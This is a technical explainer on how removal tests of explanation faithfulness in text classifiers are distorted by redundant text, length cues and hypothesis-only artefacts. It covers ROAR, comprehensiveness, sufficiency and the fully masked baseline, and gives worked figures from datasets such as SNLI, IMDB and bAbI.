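# How redundant text and label-correlated artefacts distort tests of explanation faithfulness in text classification

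## What a removal test measures

Text classification assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed set. A classifier may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or hospital records into those of patients with diabetes and those without. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell why they made a prediction by inspecting those parameters. People who build or rely on them therefore use importance measures, which score or rank the words of an input by how much they mattered to the prediction. Software usually displays the result as a heat map, with the most important words in the darkest colour.

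A heat map may highlight words that the classifier hardly used, and there is normally no known correct answer to check it against. Most automatic checks therefore use a removal test. The tester removes the words that the importance measure ranked highest and compares the drop in the classifier's performance with the drop after removing the same number of words at random. The results are easy to misread because properties of the dataset can change them as much as the quality of the explanation can.

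The best-documented tests date from 2018 to 2024, and those on text mostly used two kinds of model, BiLSTMs and RoBERTa. Both process text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) processes the tokens one by one in both directions. RoBERTa, released in 2019, is a transformer that its developers trained to fill in hidden tokens in a large body of text. Users then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of their own task.

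### Five importance measures

Write f(x) for the score that a network gives to the label in question on text x. Five measures recur in the literature:

- Attention is a set of weights that some networks use to average their internal representations of the words. The weight of word i is αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), where sᵢ is a score that the network computes for that word, so the weights add up to one.
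- The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes when the numbers that represent word i change very slightly. The length of this vector serves as the word's importance.
- Input times gradient, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, multiplies the gradient by the input itself, which leaves one signed number for each word.
- Integrated gradients take the average gradient at many points on a straight line from an empty reference input b to the real input x, and multiply it by xᵢ − bᵢ.
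- Leave-one-out is the plain difference f(x) − f(x without word i).

Importance measures differ considerably in how much computation they need. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, used 50 points for integrated gradients, which took about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient. Attention needs no extra computation where the model already computes it, but a transformer such as RoBERTa has many sets of attention weights in many layers, and there is no agreed way to turn them into one score per word. Madsen and colleagues therefore tested attention only on the BiLSTM.

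The measures also rank words differently. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention weights of BiLSTM classifiers with gradients, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged about 0.37 on film reviews. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, it averaged 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. In one negative review, the attention fell mainly on the word "waste", but they constructed different weights, centred on other words such as "was", that left the model's output practically unchanged.

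Results like these give reason for doubt, but when two rankings disagree, either or both may be wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out are not guaranteed to be right, and Madsen and colleagues argue that agreement with an unverified measure cannot verify anything. A useful test therefore has to check a ranking against the model itself.

### Faithful is not the same as convincing

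Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. The paper gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model, which may be worse than having no account.

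Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that explanations can help users make better decisions without being faithful, so users' performance is not a valid test of faithfulness. The system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heat maps and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlighted tokens had anything to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement of explanations as evidence of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

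They also doubt that a strictly faithful explanation exists. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find inputs where the explanation does not match the model's behaviour. They call for measures of degree, which might show that a method is faithful enough for sorting film reviews but too unreliable for answering questions. A removal test fits this request fairly well, since it measures how much further performance falls than under random removal for a particular model and task.

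### The test on one film review

Madsen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." It has ten tokens, counting the two full stops, so each token is 10% of the text. Suppose an importance measure ranks "great" first and "movie" second. After the top 10% is removed, the classifier receives "The movie is ____. I really liked it." After the top 20% is removed, it receives "The ____ is ____. I really liked it."

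The blanks stand for a neutral mask token that replaces each removed word. Unlike deletion, masking keeps the text the same length. Length can carry information about the label, so a test that changed it would mix the effect of the missing words with the effect of a shorter text.

For the random baseline, the tester masks one of the ten tokens at random, which will miss "great" nine times in ten. One review is too little evidence, so the tester repeats both procedures over a whole dataset and plots the classifier's performance against the share of words masked. If the importance measure ranks the words that matter highest, its curve should drop below the random one.

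DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, put the idea into two formulas that have become standard. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives, on text x, to the label it predicted from the intact text, and let r be the set of words that the explanation selects. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

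High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the selected words greatly reduces the model's confidence. For sufficiency, a lower score is better, since the selected words alone then nearly restore the original prediction. Because the number of words to select is arbitrary, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over selections of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give conflicting results for the same explanation. In a hypothetical example, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the intact review, 0.90 with "great" masked, and 0.93 when "great" is the only word left. Sufficiency is 0.02, which is very good, but comprehensiveness is 0.05, which is poor. "Great" was a sound choice, and comprehensiveness is low only because "liked" still supports the prediction when "great" is masked.

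Neither score means much without the random comparison. On film reviews, using a classifier built on BERT (a close predecessor of RoBERTa), DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.129 for attention, 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Random scores reached 0.058. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against source texts, attention reached 0.037, only slightly above the 0.034 for random scores.

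The same film reviews also show the difference between faithful and convincing explanations. Attention agreed better than LIME with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but removing the words that LIME picked harmed the model's predictions more.

### Why masked text is unfamiliar to an ordinary model

Both formulas use a classifier's output on masked text, although the classifier was trained on intact text. A review with half its words blanked out is out-of-distribution, meaning that it resembles nothing in the training data. The model's output on it may reflect the strangeness of the input as much as the loss of information.

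Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a minimal example of the problem, a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of single dictionary words. Masking the word to explain a prediction always leaves the same input, a lone mask token. No training example contained that token, so the model never learned from the labelled data what to predict for it. Its output will depend largely on the starting weights, the random seed and the training settings. These arbitrary factors therefore affect every importance score.

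RoBERTa may not handle the masked inputs in a removal test well, even though it was originally trained to fill in masked words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) give two reasons in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. Models of this type are usually trained with only 12% or 15% of the words masked, whereas a removal test masks from 0% to 100%. Fine-tuning on intact text is also likely to erase much of what the model had learned about the mask token.

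The clearest measurement of how large the effect can be comes from images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every picture of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a constant value. A network that classified 76.68% of intact pictures correctly fell to 0.5% on the degraded ones. New networks trained on the degraded pictures reached 63.53%, so about 63 of the 76 points lost came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such pictures rather than from missing information. Removal tests on text run the same risk, although the exact split does not carry over.

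For text, Hase and colleagues compared ordinary BERT models with versions also trained on partly masked copies of each example. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, they tried many random selections of words and kept the one with the best score. That selection's comprehensiveness was 55.8 points on the ordinary model and 31.6 on the one trained with masking. Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily unfamiliar inputs push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1, although it makes the ordinary model look easier to explain.

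Hooker and colleagues argue that removal tests are ambiguous, because a fall in performance may come from lost information or from the shift in the data, and the tester cannot tell which. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no ambiguity for one fixed model, because replacing the words did change that model's prediction. They object instead that people take an importance score to describe what a model has learned from data, when on unfamiliar inputs it partly reflects the model's random initialisation. In practice both arguments lead to the same remedy, which is to make masked text familiar to the model before testing on it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, still give this kind of distortion as the main limitation of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

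### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). For text, the tester trains a new model on data with the same words masked, instead of giving masked text to the old model.

1. Train a classifier on the intact data and compute the importance measure for every text, in the training set as well as the test set.
2. Rank the words of each text and mask the top 10%.
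3. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
4. Go back to the intact data and repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, training several models with different random seeds at each level.
5. Do all of this again with randomly chosen words, and compare the two curves.

The seeds matter because two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models, and a gap between the curves is meaningful only if it exceeds that variation. Hooker and colleagues used five runs per level, as did Madsen and colleagues, who adapted the method to text classification and reported 95% confidence intervals. Nine levels with five seeds require 45 trained models for one importance measure on one dataset, and the random baseline requires another 45. Sarpong and Commey count ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness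 because it controls for the shift in the data, but note that the computation it requires has confined it to small-scale use.

Retraining also means that the model being tested is no longer the one that produced the ranking, as Hooker and colleagues concede. The new model has the same architecture and is trained on the same examples, minus the masked words, but it may have learned to use different evidence. A ROAR result therefore describes how an importance measure behaves for a type of model on a given task, and cannot establish that the explanations of a particular classifier already in use are faithful.

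### What the two possible outcomes mean

If performance falls clearly further than under random masking, the top-ranked words must carry information about the label that a freshly trained model could not recover from the rest of the text. Hooker and colleagues regard this as good evidence that the original model was using those words, and they take a larger gap between the curves to mean a more faithful importance measure.

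If performance falls no more than it does with random removal, the test has not shown that the ranking is unfaithful. The measure may have picked out words that the model never used, but the data may also be redundant, meaning that the same label-relevant information occurs in more than one place in an input. In the film review, a faithful ranking marks "great", the tester masks it, and the new classifier learns to rely on "liked", so performance holds up although the explanation was correct. Hooker and colleagues pointed out, using toy data, that performance may not drop until the last redundant copy has been removed.

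The gap in the logic comes from assuming that the parts of an input contribute to a prediction independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in all tests of this type. "Great" and "liked" violate it because either word is enough for the prediction, so the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is still present. Madsen and colleagues therefore draw only two conclusions from plain ROAR, "faithful to some degree" and "unknown". To make the second more informative, they designed Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the importance measure after every round of masking.

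### Three confounds, and the datasets that show them

Three properties of a dataset can distort a removal test. The first is redundancy, which keeps performance high after the words that a correct ranking puts first are removed, because the remaining words carry the same evidence. The second is that labels may be predictable from text length or class balance. A classifier can then do well even with every word masked, so removing important words has little effect on its performance. The third applies when the input has two texts and the test explains and masks only one of them. The other text may be informative enough to predict the label on its own.

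Much of the evidence on these confounds comes from eight datasets that Madsen and colleagues reused from Jain and Wallace. SST is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and SNLI is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Diabetes and Anemia consist of anonymised hospital records from the MIMIC-III database. The three bAbI tasks consist of short, artificially generated stories, each with a question whose answer depends on one, two or three sentences of the story.

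| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Paired input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Decide whether a sentence is positive or negative | 20 | No |
| IMDB | Decide whether a film review is positive or negative | 181 | No |
| Diabetes | Detect diabetes from a patient's record | 2,207 | No |
| Anemia | Tell chronic from acute anemia | 2,267 | No |
| SNLI | Decide whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis | 16 | Yes; the hypothesis is the second text |
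| bAbI 1 | Answer a question from one supporting sentence | 38 | Yes; the question is the second text |
| bAbI 2 | Answer a question from two supporting sentences | 96 | Yes; the question is the second text |
| bAbI 3 | Answer a question from three supporting sentences | 308 | Yes; the question is the second text |

These lengths are for the BiLSTM. RoBERTa splits words into smaller pieces, so the same texts contain more tokens, and Madsen and colleagues cut its inputs off at 512 tokens. It therefore received less than a quarter of an average record on the two hospital tasks, Diabetes and Anemia, so a difference between the two models on either task may reflect the missing text as well as the architecture.

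## Check whether class balance or text length predicts the label

Before testing any explanation, it helps to know how well a classifier can do without seeing any words. The tester masks every word in the training and test texts, trains a new classifier on the masked training texts, and measures its performance on the masked test texts. The tester then compares this score, called the fully masked baseline, with the score from always guessing the most common class. The check doesn't involve an importance measure, so five training runs with different seeds are enough for a whole dataset, whereas ROAR needs 45 for each importance measure.

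As in ROAR, retraining matters because only a classifier trained on fully masked texts can learn to predict the label from whatever information remains in them.

### What a fully masked text still reveals

A fully masked text is one token repeated, so two such texts can differ only in length. A BiLSTM can detect the length as it processes the tokens in sequence, and a transformer can because it gives every token a numbered position. Software also pads the shorter texts in a batch with filler tokens, and the point where the filler begins shows the length.

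The classifier also learns from the training labels how common each class is, but that alone can't raise its score above always guessing the most common class. If the input is a single text, a score clearly above that baseline must therefore come from length. With paired inputs, the second text is still unmasked, which is why the classifier scores far above the baseline on SNLI even when every word of the premise is masked.

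A link between text length and label may be an accident of data collection, or it may be real. Expensive insurance claims, for example, tend to produce longer files. Both kinds of link affect a removal test in the same way, because importance measures rank individual words and the length of a text is not a property of any one word.

### Results on seven datasets

Madsen and colleagues ran this check on their datasets. The table shows their results in per cent, along with the available drop, which is performance on intact text minus the fully masked baseline. This is normally the largest drop a removal test can show. The drops here are differences between their rounded figures.

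| Dataset | Majority guess | BiLSTM, fully masked | RoBERTa, fully masked | Available drop, BiLSTM | Available drop, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 33 | 33 | 33 | 49 | 61 |
| IMDB | 34 | 33 | 33 | 57 | 62 |
| Anemia | 39 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 45 |
| Diabetes | 45 | 45 | 45 | 36 | 31 |
| bAbI 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 85 | 85 |
| bAbI 2 | 19 | 16 | 17 | 52 | 83 |
| bAbI 3 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 40 | 63 |

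The first four rows use macro-F1, which is why a majority guess scores only 34% on a two-class task, even though guessing one of two equally common classes is right half the time. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score combines the share of its texts that the classifier found with the share of the classifier's guesses for that class that were right. If the classes are equally common and the classifier always answers "positive", F1 is 67% for the positive class and 0% for the negative one, so the average is 33%. The bAbI rows use accuracy.

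No fully masked classifier in the table scores more than two points above the majority guess. The largest gap is RoBERTa's on Anemia (41% against 39%), which is trivial beside an available drop of 45 points. On the bAbI tasks the classifier could still read the question, but this evidently helped little. Madsen and colleagues conclude that length hardly matters in these datasets, and the figures support this. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for newer language models.

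The choice of performance measure matters most when the classes are unbalanced. On Diabetes, the majority guess has a macro-F1 of 45%, which implies that about 82% of the test records belong to one class. The majority guess would therefore score 82% on accuracy, and even a perfect classifier could lose only 18 points when its words were removed. The tester should use the same measure for the majority guess, the fully masked baseline and the removal curves, preferably one that does not reward guessing the common class.

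However, macro-F1 can miss a weak length cue. Suppose short texts have a 10% chance of belonging to the rarer class and long texts have a 40% chance. A classifier that picks the likelier class for each text will always pick the more common one, so its macro-F1 will match the majority-class baseline. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) would reveal the cue. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random text from one class than to a random text from the other, so 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect separation.

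### Where length does predict the label

The reassuring results hold only for the datasets in the table. In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022) say that most public datasets are free of the problem but that private collections in medicine and insurance may have it. They encountered it in their own work on insurance claims, where files for catastrophic claims have a different length profile from files for basic claims.

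One experiment tested how a classifier reacts when text length predicts the label. Its training data came from Yelp-Polarity, a set of positive and negative reviews, but included only negative reviews longer than 127 tokens and positive reviews shorter than that. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on this data classified 100% of test reviews correctly when they followed the same pattern and 0% when they followed the opposite one, so it had learned only length. A larger RoBERTa and two other transformers, ELECTRA and BigBird, gave nearly the same results.

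The altered model relied entirely on length, so its accuracy on the unaltered test set measures how well its length rule works on real reviews, though Baillargeon and Lamontagne do not discuss this. That accuracy was 56% on Yelp and 53% on a similar set of Amazon reviews, compared with 50% for random guessing. Length is a very weak cue in both, which fits their view of public datasets.

Surface features such as text length predict the label much better in some recent benchmarks. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) audited 15 datasets with a simple classifier that used six surface features of a text, including its word count and number of negations. In HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with invented ones, the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and the classifier reached an AUC of 0.973. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000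 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA and inherited the flaw. In MedHallu, a similar medical benchmark, word count alone gave an AUC of 0.710, and all six features together gave 0.821. On the yes/no questions in BoolQ, the classifier was close to chance, with an AUC of 0.525.

A high score in such an audit can come from features other than length. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the six features reached 0.715, and dropping word count lowered it only to 0.709. The main cue was negation, which disappears when every word is masked. Only a classifier restricted to length, or the fully masked baseline itself, isolates the label signal that remains after masking.

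The length of a language model's answer can also help predict whether the answer is false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of factual questions and found that simple length statistics often detected false answers as well as or better than elaborate methods.

These audits mostly concern short answers to questions. For ordinary single-text classification, there are few published figures on how well length alone predicts the label, and average lengths are a poor substitute. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) reports mean lengths of 436.7 and 395.8 tokens for the two classes of a widely used fake-news collection. That gap of about 10% could separate the classes well if lengths varied little within each class, but it would be almost useless if they varied a lot. Baillargeon and Lamontagne suggest checking how much the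 two length distributions overlap, which takes minutes. The fully masked baseline is still the better guide, because it uses the same kind of classifier and the same input length limit as the removal test.

### Why masking is still better than deletion

Masking does not hide a text's length, because the total number of tokens stays the same. The number of masks also varies with length. At the 10% level, the tester masks 2 words of a 20-word sentence and about 227 words of a 2,267-word hospital record. Length is equally available at every point of the explanation curve and the random curve, so it gives neither an advantage, but it sets a floor below which performance will not normally fall.

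Deletion would make this problem worse because it shortens the text. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative if it is longer than 127 tokens. Deleting 10% of a 140-token review leaves 126 tokens, so the prediction flips to positive whichever words are deleted. A test without retraining would count this flip as an effect of the missing words.

Retraining solves part of the problem, because the new classifier can learn a lower length threshold for the shortened texts. But at 100% deletion, every text is empty, so the classifier could only guess the majority class. The last part of the drop in performance would then come from losing length information rather than words. Masking preserves text length even when every word is masked, so the fully masked baseline can measure the effect of length.

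### When length alone is almost enough

In an invented collection of 1,000 customer letters, half are complaints and half are enquiries. Of the 500 complaints, 445 are longer than 100 words, and 445 of the 500 enquiries are shorter. Labelling the longer letters as complaints and the rest as enquiries classifies 890 letters correctly, an accuracy of 89%. A classifier trained on the intact letters reaches 90%.

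If the tester masks the most important words and retrains, accuracy can hardly fall below 89%, because the new classifier can still use length. The same limit applies if the tester masks random words. Accuracy can therefore drop from 90% by only one point, or ten of the 1,000 letters. The sampling error of 90% accuracy on 1,000 letters is also about one point, and variation between training runs adds to it. Madsen and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval more than three points wide over five runs of the BiLSTM on intact Anemia records.

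A perfect importance measure and a useless one would therefore produce the same flat curves, so the test cannot distinguish them. The small drop also makes RACU unstable, since RACU is a summary score for the gap between the curves.

Madsen and colleagues write that if length predicts the class well, then in principle "no tokens are important", and nobody can comment on the faithfulness of an importance measure. The second claim is right for a test with retraining, but the first confuses what the task requires with what a particular classifier does. A classifier for the letters might rely on the word "refund" and ignore length. Masking "refund" would then harm its predictions, and an explanation that ranked the word first would be faithful. The retrained classifier performs well only because it uses different evidence.

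Real classifiers do use words alongside a length cue. Baillargeon and Lamontagne also trained models on Yelp reviews whose class lengths overlapped to varying degrees, and tested them on reviews where length pointed to the wrong label. A classifier that used length alone would get all of these wrong. The model trained with 80% overlap still got 89% right, and the one trained with 50% overlap got 43% right. Accuracy fell to 0% only when there was no overlap. Each result comes from a single training run, but the trend is steady, and the correct answers at partial overlap must have come from the words.

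How much a classifier relies on length also depends on how reliable the words are. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, selected news articles and film plots so that length usually predicted the right label in training and always predicted a wrong one in testing. They trained a single layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT. Test accuracy was 75% on the news articles and 54% on the plots, so the classifiers were still relying heavily on the words. After they gave 20% of the training examples a wrong label, which made the words less reliable, accuracy fell to 42% and 20%.

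The claim that no words matter is justified only if text length separates the classes completely. Otherwise, a flat curve does not show whether the original classifier used words, length or both.

### What to do if the check fails

The simplest fix is to remove texts whose length reveals their label. Baillargeon and Lamontagne removed every training text whose length fell outside the range shared by both classes. For Yelp data with 50% overlap, this raised accuracy on the unaltered test set from 75% to 98%, and for Amazon data with 25% overlap, from 60% to 95%. They also tried lengthening short texts and shortening long ones with words supplied by RoBERTa. This helped much less, and in one case accuracy fell from 94% to 87%.

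Length can still predict the label after both classes are trimmed to the same range. Both may run from 90 to 230 tokens, for example, while most of the short texts are positive and most of the long ones negative. The tester should repeat the fully masked baseline after trimming and, if it is still more accurate than guessing the majority class, keep equal numbers from each class within narrow bands of length. This can remove much of the data. Namjoo and colleagues used a comparable procedure on TruthfulQA, removing the answer pairs that most strengthened the surface cues, and had to discard 314 of 790 pairs to lower the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528.

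Changing how the classifier learns is less useful here. Grunenwald and colleagues penalised evidence whose reliability varied between two parts of the training data, which raised accuracy under misleading lengths from 75% to 83% on the news articles and from 54% to 71% on the plots. But the length cue is still in the data, so a classifier retrained on masked texts without the same penalty would learn it again, and the fully masked baseline would stay as high as before.

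## Check whether the second text in a pair predicts the label

In paired tasks, testers usually mask only one text, so the fully masked baseline measures how well a classifier performs on the other text alone. If it performs almost as well as it does with both texts, a removal test has only a small drop in performance to measure.

### Why testers mask only one text

The convention comes from the BiLSTM of Jain and Wallace, which Madsen and colleagues reused. For a pair, it processes the two texts with separate BiLSTMs and computes attention weights only for the main text. The score behind the weight of word i is

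sᵢ = v · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

where hᵢ represents word i of the main text, q summarises the whole second text, and the network learns v, W₁ and W₂ in training. The second text influences the weights through q, but its own words get none, so attention cannot rank them. To keep the comparison fair, Madsen and colleagues left the second text out of every other importance measure as well. They did the same for RoBERTa, although it processes both texts as one sequence and gradients could easily rank the words of both.

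In the bAbI tasks, testers mask the story and leave the question visible. This is reasonable, since a story without a question has no right answer, as Madsen and colleagues explain in their later paper on masked fine-tuning (training a classifier on partly masked inputs). In SNLI, testers mask the premise and leave the hypothesis visible. This choice is only a convention, since deciding whether one sentence follows from another requires both.

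Attention may also play a larger role in paired tasks because its weights depend on both texts. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that altering the attention weights of trained models mattered much less for single texts than for pairs. The removal tests of Madsen and colleagues show a less clear split. Attention was the most faithful of the four measures for the BiLSTM on SNLI, but it also scored highest on Diabetes, a single-text task.

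### The available drop on SNLI

The BiLSTM still classified 67% of the SNLI test pairs correctly with every word of the premise masked, and RoBERTa classified 71% correctly. Always guessing the most common class gives 34%. The table shows that this leaves little for a removal test to measure.

| SNLI, per cent correct | BiLSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts intact | 78 | 91 |
| Premise fully masked | 67 | 71 |
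| Available drop | 11 | 20 |
| Available drop if the masked score were 34% | 44 | 57 |

The visible hypothesis therefore hides three quarters of the drop that the BiLSTM could otherwise have shown, and about two thirds of RoBERTa's.

A drop of 11 points is still easy to detect. SNLI has 9,824 test pairs, so the sampling error of a score near 78% is about 0.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval over five training runs was half a point wide. A good ranking can therefore produce a clearly lower curve than a random one, unlike in the customer-letter example.

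The small available drop makes raw gaps misleading. A five-point gap between the random and explanation curves is almost half of the BiLSTM's available drop on SNLI, but less than a tenth of its available drop on IMDB. For RoBERTa on SNLI, the same gap would be a quarter of the available drop.

The BiLSTM figure also depends on how well the classifier was trained. Jain and Wallace reported 88% on SNLI for the same architecture, ten points more than Madsen and colleagues obtained. If the fully masked baseline stayed at 67%, a BiLSTM that scored 88% would have an available drop of 21 points, almost twice as large. A tester who gets a small available drop should therefore check the intact score as well as the masked one.

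### How the labels got into the hypotheses

SNLI's creators showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write three new sentences about it: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The caption became the premise, and the three sentences became hypotheses labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) argues that workers found shortcuts for writing each kind of sentence, and that these shortcuts left recognisable patterns in the text.

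One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock, replacing exact details with vaguer ones. For neutral, the worker added a purpose, writing that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family. For contradiction, the worker used a negation, writing that she was not taking money for any of the sticks.

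Gururangan and colleagues found the same habits across the dataset. Entailed hypotheses often contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Neutral ones contain added details such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite". Contradictions contain "nobody" and "no", or "sleeping", which contradicts a caption about almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. In the example they gave, two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors" for entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral.

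Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly single words point to a label. For each word w and label l they computed

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

which is the share of the word's occurrences that fall under that label. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would score about 0.33. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in contradictions, so it scored 1.00. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction over 108 occurrences, and "tall" scored 0.93 for neutral over 44.

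No single word explains much of how well the hypothesis predicts the label. None of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most closely tied to contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. A classifier has to combine many weak cues, including length. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with at most 5 are entailments.

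Together these traces let a fairly simple classifier often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, which uses only single words and adjacent word pairs, on SNLI hypotheses and reached 67.0%. Poliak and colleagues reached 69.0% with a BiLSTM. Madsen and colleagues obtained similar scores of 67% and 71% with a masked premise, which suggests that the number of masks in the premise adds very little.

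An ordinary classifier may still use the premise even when a hypothesis-only classifier scores highly. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test pairs into easy ones, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. Three leading models of the time, which used both texts, scored 92% to 93% on the easy pairs and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on artefacts in the hypotheses. But a model that ruled out fastText's wrong answer and guessed between the other two labels would score only about 50% on the hard pairs, so the three models were probably using the premise as well.

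A removal test can miss this use of the premise for the same reason it can miss the use of "refund" in the customer letters. Suppose the original classifier compares "guitar" in the premise with "piano" in the hypothesis, which also contains "nobody". After the tester masks "guitar" and retrains, the new classifier can use "nobody" instead and still answer correctly.

### Pairs that people did not write to order

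The second text can predict the label even when workers did not write it for a given label. Poliak and colleagues trained hypothesis-only classifiers on ten datasets and beat the majority guess on six, including some whose hypotheses came from rules or templates. The table shows seven of the ten. Its last column subtracts the hypothesis-only score from the best published result with both texts in 2018, which shows roughly how far the score could drop when the first text is removed.

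| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Majority guess | Hypothesis only | Best with both texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for each label | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 | 20.3 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them for each label | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 | 25.1 |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 | 10.7 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 | 27.7 |
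| FN+ | One word replaced in the premise | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 | 19.4 |
| SPR | Templates about a participant in an event | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 | −6.0 |
| DPR | Pronoun in the premise replaced by a noun | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 | −0.5 |

SPR has the highest hypothesis-only score because of general knowledge rather than writers' habits. Anyone can judge some of its hypotheses without the premise, such as statements that some experts, or a campaign, were sentient. The hypothesis-only classifier even beat the best published result on SPR. On FN+, grammar helped predict the label. Replacing a word with a bad substitute often made the sentence ungrammatical, and such sentences were usually labelled "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses with each label that their classifier had labelled correctly. Only 20% of the "not entailed" hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 88% of the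 "entailed" ones.

A low hypothesis-only score is not sufficient either. On DPR, the hypothesis-only model did no better than guessing, but neither did the best published classifier, so a removal test would have had nothing to measure.

The bAbI questions alone barely help a classifier predict the answer, as the fully masked scores in the previous section showed. A question such as "Where is Mary?" limits the answer to a place but doesn't identify which one, since the same question can follow many stories with different answers. For RoBERTa on the first bAbI task, this leaves an available drop of 85 points, more than four times the figure for SNLI. A dataset's suitability therefore depends much more on whether the visible text narrows down the label than on whether the inputs are paired.

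### Other paired tasks

In their paper on masked fine-tuning, Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa on seven more paired tasks. MultiNLI, RTE and CB are inference tasks like SNLI. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in BoolQ it answers a yes/no question about a passage. In MRPC, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QQP whether two questions do.

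The paper charts the fully masked results without giving numbers, but dividing one of its other scores by another gives a rough estimate of the random curve's average height above the fully masked baseline. The first score is the area between the random and explanation curves. The second, RACU, is that area divided by the area between the random curve and the baseline. On SNLI, for example, the gradient scored 8.9 and 62.2%, which puts the random curve an average of about 14 points above the baseline (8.9 / 0.622).

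The random curve starts at the intact score and normally falls, so the available drop should be at least as large as this average height. The drop should also be no larger than the difference between the intact score and the majority guess, unless the masked classifier does worse than guessing. The last column of the table gives both limits.

| Task | Masked text | Visible text | Intact score | Majority guess | Available drop, estimated limits |
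|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Premise | Hypothesis | 91 | 34 | 14 to 57 |
| MultiNLI | Premise | Hypothesis | 87 | 35 | 18 to 52 |
| RTE | First sentence | Second sentence | 75 | 47 | 13 to 28 |
| CB | Premise | Hypothesis | 65 | 22 | 31 to 43 |
| QNLI | Sentence | Question | 92 | 51 | 31 to 41 |
| BoolQ | Passage | Question | 80 | 62 | 8 to 18 |
| MRPC | First sentence | Second sentence | 86 | 41 | 21 to 45 |
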